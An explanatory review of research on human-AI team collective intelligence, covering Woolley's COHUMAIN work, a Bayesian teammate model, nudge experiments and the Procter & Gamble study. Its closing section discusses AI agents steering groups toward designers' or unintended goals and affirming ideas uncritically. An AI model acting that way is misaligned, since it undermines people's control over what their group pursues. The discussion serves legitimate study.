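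They also describe three roles for AI. An assistant helps one person think, as when the agent finds a permit for Omar. A coach helps the group coordinate, as when it suggests moving work from Dana to Ines. A diagnostician looks for signs of trouble, such as Ines's silence. One system can play all three roles, but the roles require different information. An assistant can work from one person's request, while a diagnostician has to monitor everyone. In 2023 many tools supported individual memory and attention, but very few helped a group coordinate its attention or agree on goals.

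Gupta's dissertation gives a formula that a diagnostician could use. It scores a team's effort, the spread of work and the match between tasks and skills from 0 to 1, then multiplies the three scores, so a high score in one area cannot offset a low score in another. A team with perfect scores for spread and skill but only .6 for effort gets .6 overall. If work also piles up on one person and the spread score drops to .5, the total falls to .3. In the simulation, this index followed a pattern similar to the groups' actual performance. The three scores measure much the same things as collaboration process, the best predictor of c in the 2021 analysis, but effort is far easier to measure in a simulated agent than in a person.

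Gupta and colleagues recommend instance-based learning for the AI member's own reasoning. An agent that learns this way stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result. It values an action by averaging past results, giving more weight to those it is more likely to recall. Recent and frequent experiences are easier to recall, as they are for people, and such models' predictions of others' actions have agreed with those of human observers. In those experiments, however, the models and the people only watched another agent act, while a teammate also has to use such predictions to decide what to do.

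### A Bayesian model of teammates

Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, turned part of this thinking into an algorithm. They used recorded chats from an experiment in which 145 people, in 29 teams of five, tried to identify the culprit in an art theft from five possible answers. Each person received one shared clue and one private clue, then chatted by text for five minutes with some or all of their teammates.

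The researchers later built a simulated agent for each person. It received the same clues and messages, which the researchers had coded by hand as a strong or weak yes or no to particular answers. Each agent kept one set of probabilities for its own person's beliefs and another for each teammate who could message that person. It updated them after every message:

new belief ∝ old belief × (message weight)^(−ln old belief)

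The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a teammate writes that an answer might be right, a message with a weight of 1.4. Before rescaling, the message multiplies that answer's probability by 1.72 if the agent had put it at .2, but by only 1.04 if the agent had put it at .9, so repeating what a teammate already believes changes little.

To choose an answer, the agent combines its own belief with what it thinks a teammate believes:

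combined belief ∝ own belief × (teammate's inferred belief)^α

The exponent α sets how much weight the teammate gets. At 0 the agent ignores the teammate, and at 1 it gives both beliefs equal weight. With several teammates, the agent multiplies in one such term per teammate. The following example sets α to .95, the value in Westby and Riedl's most accurate version.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Options 3, 4 and 5 (each) |
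|---|---|---|---|
| Own belief | .40 | .30 | .10 |
| Teammate's inferred belief | .10 | .60 | .10 |
| Product before rescaling | .045 | .185 | .011 |
| Combined belief | 17% | 70% | 4% |

On its own, the agent would have chosen option 1, but it switches to option 2 because its preference was weak and the teammate is fairly sure. Any α above about .16 would produce the same switch. But the rule treats the two beliefs as separate evidence, so if both came from the clue that everyone received, multiplying them would count that clue twice.

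People in the experiment answered correctly 66.2% of the time, and the most accurate version of the agents did so 77.2% of the time. Westby and Riedl then simulated interventions in which each agent passed on messages it had seen, choosing for each teammate the one that would bring that teammate's inferred belief closest to the agent's own. This raised accuracy to 82.1%. Passing on messages at random raised it to 79.0%, so the method of choosing messages accounts for 3.1 of the 4.9 points gained.

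The two higher scores come from the simulated agents' answers, not people's. No live team received these messages, so the experiment cannot support the paper's claim that the agent could raise a human–AI team above what people achieve alone. People might not have used the extra information. In the original experiment, people did worse when they had more people to talk to, while the agents did better. Westby and Riedl had also tuned the 77.2% version to be as accurate as possible on the same 29 teams. The version that best explained people's actual decisions reached 72.8%. An agent would also spread its mistakes, because it picks messages that spread its own belief.

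The model may be more useful for measuring teamwork. Westby and Riedl used the first quarter of a team's messages to estimate how well members chose information their teammates lacked. This estimate explained about 8% of the variation in final performance, compared with at most 3% for the Eyes test in the 2021 data. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, which was tested on a single task that depends on sharing information, while the Eyes test was used to predict performance on many kinds of task.

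### Hybrid intelligence and generative AI

Hybrid intelligence systems combine human and artificial abilities to do better than either alone. Cui and Yasseri (2024) review this field in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* and call the three transactive systems essential for collective intelligence to emerge. Their own framework is a network with layers for thinking, information and physical contact, and it includes five roles for AI: assistant, teammate, coach, manager and embodied partner, such as a robot. They use the transactive systems to help describe the thinking layer, but they do not test the model. In 938 cases that combine AI with collective intelligence, they found that AI served mainly as a tool for analysing data. Few of these systems resembled the AI member described in COHUMAIN.

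Two papers from October 2026 examine transactive memory between one person and a generative AI tool. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly used such tools at work. The interviewees had learned what the AI was good at, but it kept no lasting record of what they knew. One complained that everything was "lost again" in a new chat. Interviewees also kept using the AI for facts they did not trust and checked its answers, whereas Wegner's theory suggests they would drop an unreliable source. The paper builds directly on Wegner and does not cite Gupta or Woolley, so interest in transactive memory is not always a sign of their influence. Some assistants now carry information from one chat to the next, so the lack of lasting memory is a limitation of particular products.

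*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) cites COHUMAIN and reports a survey of 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. Students who divided and coordinated work with the AI were somewhat more likely to say they had thought critically about its output. The correlation was .17, or 3% of the variance, and the survey measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question and a follow-up about methods. Trust in the AI's expertise, one of the usual signs of a working transactive memory system, had almost no correlation with critical thinking (.03). The survey cannot show whether coordination or critical thinking came first, since students who think critically may also be better at dividing up work.

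Both papers study pairs and cover only memory, so they leave open whether an AI member makes a whole team more capable. Building a feature into an AI component does not prove that the team has the corresponding ability. If a developer gave the water department's agent a permanent record of everyone's expertise, the team's memory system would improve only if questions then reached the right people and their answers improved the work. Researchers could test this by giving the record to some teams and not to others, then comparing their performance on varied tasks.

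## Whether AI should support or replace collective human judgment

Woolley thinks AI should help people work together while people stay in charge. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Explore How AI Can Strengthen, Not Replace, Human Collaboration* (2025), she and the other COHUMAIN researchers describe AI as a partner that works under human direction and caution against treating it like any other teammate. Woolley expects AI to do better as a facilitator, for example by nudging colleagues to check in with each other, than as a manager.

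In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Organization Design*, Woolley distinguishes two uses of AI. As an individual production technology, it helps one person produce more, which she warns could fragment work and isolate people. As a coordination technology, it helps people find each other's expertise, agree on priorities and arrange joint work. In the water department, for example, the same model could tell Dana what new pipes will cost, so she never speaks to Omar, or it could refer her to him.

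In *Woolley and Team Explore AI's Potential for Enhancing Teams' Collective Intelligence*, DeJeu and Woolley (2025) describe an app that Woolley's team is testing with people who share the care of an elderly adult, but they warn that teams could rely on AI so much that members stop communicating. Woolley and 27 others wrote *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever*, Burton warns that language models can overlook minority views and create a false sense of agreement.

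The argument for her position, which she and her colleagues make across several papers, has four premises:

- How a group works together matters more to its performance than how skilled its members are.
- AI can improve how a group works together.
- AI that takes over coordination weakens the group's own memory and attention.
- Designers set the goals of AI agents, so the people who work with those agents need ways to influence the goals.

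The premise about skill comes from the 2021 analysis, in which collaboration process predicted c better than members' skill did. But a predictor's importance in such an analysis depends on how much it varies, and those groups included only people. If one member could do every task far better than the rest, that member's skill might matter more than how the group worked.

### Attempts to improve teamwork with software

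*Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration* (Gupta, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Woolley co-authored, tested whether simple software could improve how strangers work together online. According to the Tepper School of Business, the researchers recruited more than 500 online workers and formed almost 170 groups of three or four. Each group received either one of four nudges from a bot or no nudge.

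| What the nudge did | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompted members to discuss their skills and how to use them | Collective intelligence rose |
| Prompted members to agree at the start of each task who would do what | No effect |
| Prompted members to discuss assignments, gaps and conflicts, then check off finished work | Weaker task strategy, which indirectly lowered collective intelligence |
| Showed how much effort each member was contributing relative to the others | Less total effort, which indirectly lowered collective intelligence |

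The harm to collective intelligence is less certain than the harm to effort. It is an indirect effect, meaning that the nudge reduced effort and groups that made less effort scored lower. The researchers randomly assigned the nudges but not effort, so something else could explain why those groups scored lower. With about 34 groups per condition, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the nudge that showed no effect.

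Carnegie Mellon University's *In Study, Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes Failed to Boost Performance* (2026) describes how Woolley and other colleagues later tried live feedback with teams of four on an online search-and-rescue task. In one experiment, teams saw measures of their effort, use of skills and coordination strategy. They changed their behaviour but performed no better than teams without feedback. In another, teams saw only the effort measure and performed worse because they paid less attention to strategy.

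Effort was the measure most strongly associated with performance in earlier research, yet displaying it backfired in both studies. A measure can therefore predict good teamwork without being useful to show a team. Similarly, an AI in COHUMAIN's diagnostician role could detect a problem correctly and still make it worse by reporting it. The researchers suggest that teams may benefit more from well-timed chances to reflect on what happened, but these experiments did not test that.

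The evidence that AI can improve collaboration is thin. One of the four prompts helped, and it got people to talk about their skills rather than coordinating for them. None of these tools could interpret the conversation as a current language model could, so prompts with better timing and wording might produce better results.

### What people stop doing when a tool keeps track

Gupta and colleagues' COHUMAIN paper describes an earlier study in which Gupta and Woolley gave teams a digital dashboard that tracked what each member knew and specialised in. The dashboard harmed collective cognition and performance when teams were small enough for members to keep track of this themselves. This is likely because people in a small team learn who knows what by asking each other, and the dashboard gave them less reason to ask.

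The finding covers fewer cases than the premise it supports. The harm occurred in small teams, but a team of forty may need a dashboard to keep track of everyone's expertise. A dashboard also only displays information, whereas an AI coordinator would assign the work. Gupta and colleagues rely on an older study of human teams for the claim that such a coordinator would weaken motivation and shared attention.

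A team also may not lose anything when its members remember less. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, who found that when people expect to find information online again, they remember less of it but remember better where to find it. In Wegner's theory, the same division of labour between two people is an advantage. Remembering less hurts the team when the tool fails or gives wrong answers, so a good experiment would let teams work with an AI coordinator for some weeks and then take it away.

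Allen Brown, a doctoral student who works with Woolley, studies a more immediate drawback of the monitoring that an AI coordinator needs. Carnegie Mellon University reports that people felt more vulnerable when they thought an AI was evaluating them, but felt relatively secure talking to another person even when they expected to be judged. If members say less because they feel watched, the AI will also have less information about who can do what.

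### One person with AI or two people without it

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Organization Science*, June 2026) tested whether AI can do a colleague's part in teamwork. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

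Participants spent a day in 2024 developing new ideas for their own business units. Those with AI used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

| | Average quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
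| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, with half the labour. Adding a colleague to a person with AI raised average quality by only 0.02. AI also supplied some of the perspective that a colleague from another department normally would. Technical staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. People who used AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those who worked alone without it.

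These results count against the view that using AI alone makes people's work worse, at least over a day. They do not test Woolley's concern about isolation, which would take longer to develop. A balanced proposal is good for one project, but if every employee's proposals shift towards the same balance, the company as a whole may have less variety to choose from. *The Cybernetic Teammate* found no narrowing in the range of quality among each participant's ideas, but ideas can vary just as much in quality while becoming more alike.

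Pairs with AI placed 15% of their proposals in the top tenth, compared with 7.7% for individuals with AI. This advantage disappears once one counts the labour, provided that the company can recognise the better of two proposals. If two people each worked alone with AI, the chance that at least one of them would reach the top tenth is 1 − (1 − .077)², or 14.8%, assuming that their results are independent.

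People without AI were better at choosing among their ideas. Every participant or pair wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people who used AI and 20% for a random choice. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI may affirm ideas that a human colleague would have challenged. People who used AI still chose better ideas on average, because they had better ideas to choose from.

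Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of AI's benefit to people working alone came from replacing a colleague's help. AI improved individuals' work by .37 standard deviations but pairs' work by only .15, and the researchers attribute the difference to the help partners already gave each other. They call the 60% estimate indicative, and it is very uncertain because the .15 improvement is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

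### Comparisons with AI alone

The Procter & Gamble experiment had no AI-only condition. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so it is unclear how much the participants added.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, a long-standing collaborator of Woolley's, addressed this question in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone. It outperformed both when people were better at the task than AI, but did worse than AI alone when AI was better. The combination did worst on decisions and relatively well on creating content.

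The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested systems far weaker than current ones. If the same pattern holds, human involvement will make results worse on more tasks as AI improves. People could avoid this if they knew exactly when to defer to the AI. Still, Woolley's case for keeping people involved cannot rest on a general claim that groups combining people and AI perform best.

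Some of the losses fit her emphasis on collaboration. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which team performance declined even when the AI was better than people at the task, because trust fell and coordination failed. Woolley could reasonably answer that the team needed a better process, but a manager could just as reasonably decide to remove the people, and the study cannot show which remedy would work better.

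### How AI changes the way people talk

AI can also affect a group after its members have stopped using it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked 97 people to answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. The researchers secretly instructed it to be warm with some participants and formal with others. Each participant then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

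Participants would repeat task words such as "customer" anyway, so the researchers needed a baseline. They compared the words in each utterance with those used by the participant's own AI, and then with those used by an AI from the opposite condition. The average overlap was 3.00 words with the participant's own AI and 2.79 with the other. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .02), but it is only about one extra word in every five utterances.

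In a second experiment, 20 teams of three or four solved a puzzle over video while a supposed AI voice assistant, actually a set of recordings played at fixed intervals, gave hints. After the assistant used a term for an important part of the puzzle, the team's use of that term rose by 6 percentage points, or by 15 points when the hints were helpful and the voice sounded human. Riedl and colleagues also report effects on attention, shared understanding of the task and social cohesion. Only five teams used each version of the assistant. No team received its hints from a person, so people may pick up useful words from any source in the same way.

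Nia Nixon and colleagues found larger social effects in an experiment they ran in autumn 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026). Students in 33 small groups had about 18 minutes to decide whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, an AI with the persona of a fellow student took one of the three places. It talked the most in every group it joined and contributed the least new information. The two people in those groups were less responsive to each other and felt a weaker sense of belonging. Because the AI took a person's place, the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding an AI from that of having one fewer human teammate.

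Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be part of a group's technological context. That description fits this kind of influence better than "tool" or "teammate" does. People expect a tool to stop affecting them when they put it down. A human teammate has a lasting influence too, but also has to live with what the team decides. Like the layout of an office, an AI's vocabulary can affect how colleagues talk even if none of them chose it or noticed it. The effect in any one conversation may be small, but a single product can have the same effect on a very large number of teams.

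### Who decides what a group pursues

Designers choose much of that vocabulary, and according to Gupta and colleagues they also choose the AI agents' goals. The COHUMAIN paper assumes that AI agents, unlike people, cannot choose their own ultimate goals, so an agent's goals may include profit for a company outside the group. An assistant would mostly adapt to its user, while a coach could push harder to change what people do. Gupta and colleagues warn that more capable agents will become better at steering people, and that society will lose and collective intelligence will fall unless people have clear ways to influence the agents' goals.

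They acknowledge that their assumption may not hold in future, and that employees also work towards goals set by someone else. The assumption also leaves out goals that nobody chose. Developers train language models on examples and feedback, which can produce behaviour they did not intend. This strengthens the case for human influence, because an agent's designer would not always know what goal it is pursuing.

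No experiment has tested the separate prediction that collective intelligence will fall. If an AI steered a group towards the AI designer's goals, the group could still do well on every task in a test of c, so the c factor can't be used to determine who should choose a group's tasks.

Woolley's position contains two claims that need different support. The first is that groups perform better when they include people. Whether this is true depends on the task and on how good the available AI is, so more capable AI could prove it wrong. The second is that people should decide what a group pursues, and better AI performance is not evidence against that claim.

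In the water department, an AI might forecast costs and lead exposure better than Dana, Omar and Ines together. But its forecasts would not settle whether to start with schools or with the cheapest streets, because that depends on how much extra protection for children is worth compared with replacing more pipes for the same money. Someone would still have to decide whose wishes count and whether to trust the AI's account of them, even if the AI could learn what residents want and represent them more fairly than three officials do. If residents chose to delegate the decision to an AI and could take it back, they would still be in charge.

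"Human direction" also doesn't fully describe what Woolley's argument requires, since an AI's designers are human too. Gupta and colleagues want the people who work with an agent to be able to change what it pursues. A final vote may not let them do that if the same AI wrote the options and supplied the words they used to discuss them. The participants at Procter & Gamble made the final choice among their own ideas, and those with AI were worse at picking the best one. A team could protect its judgment by agreeing on its priorities before it consults the AI, and researchers could test whether teams that do this make different choices.
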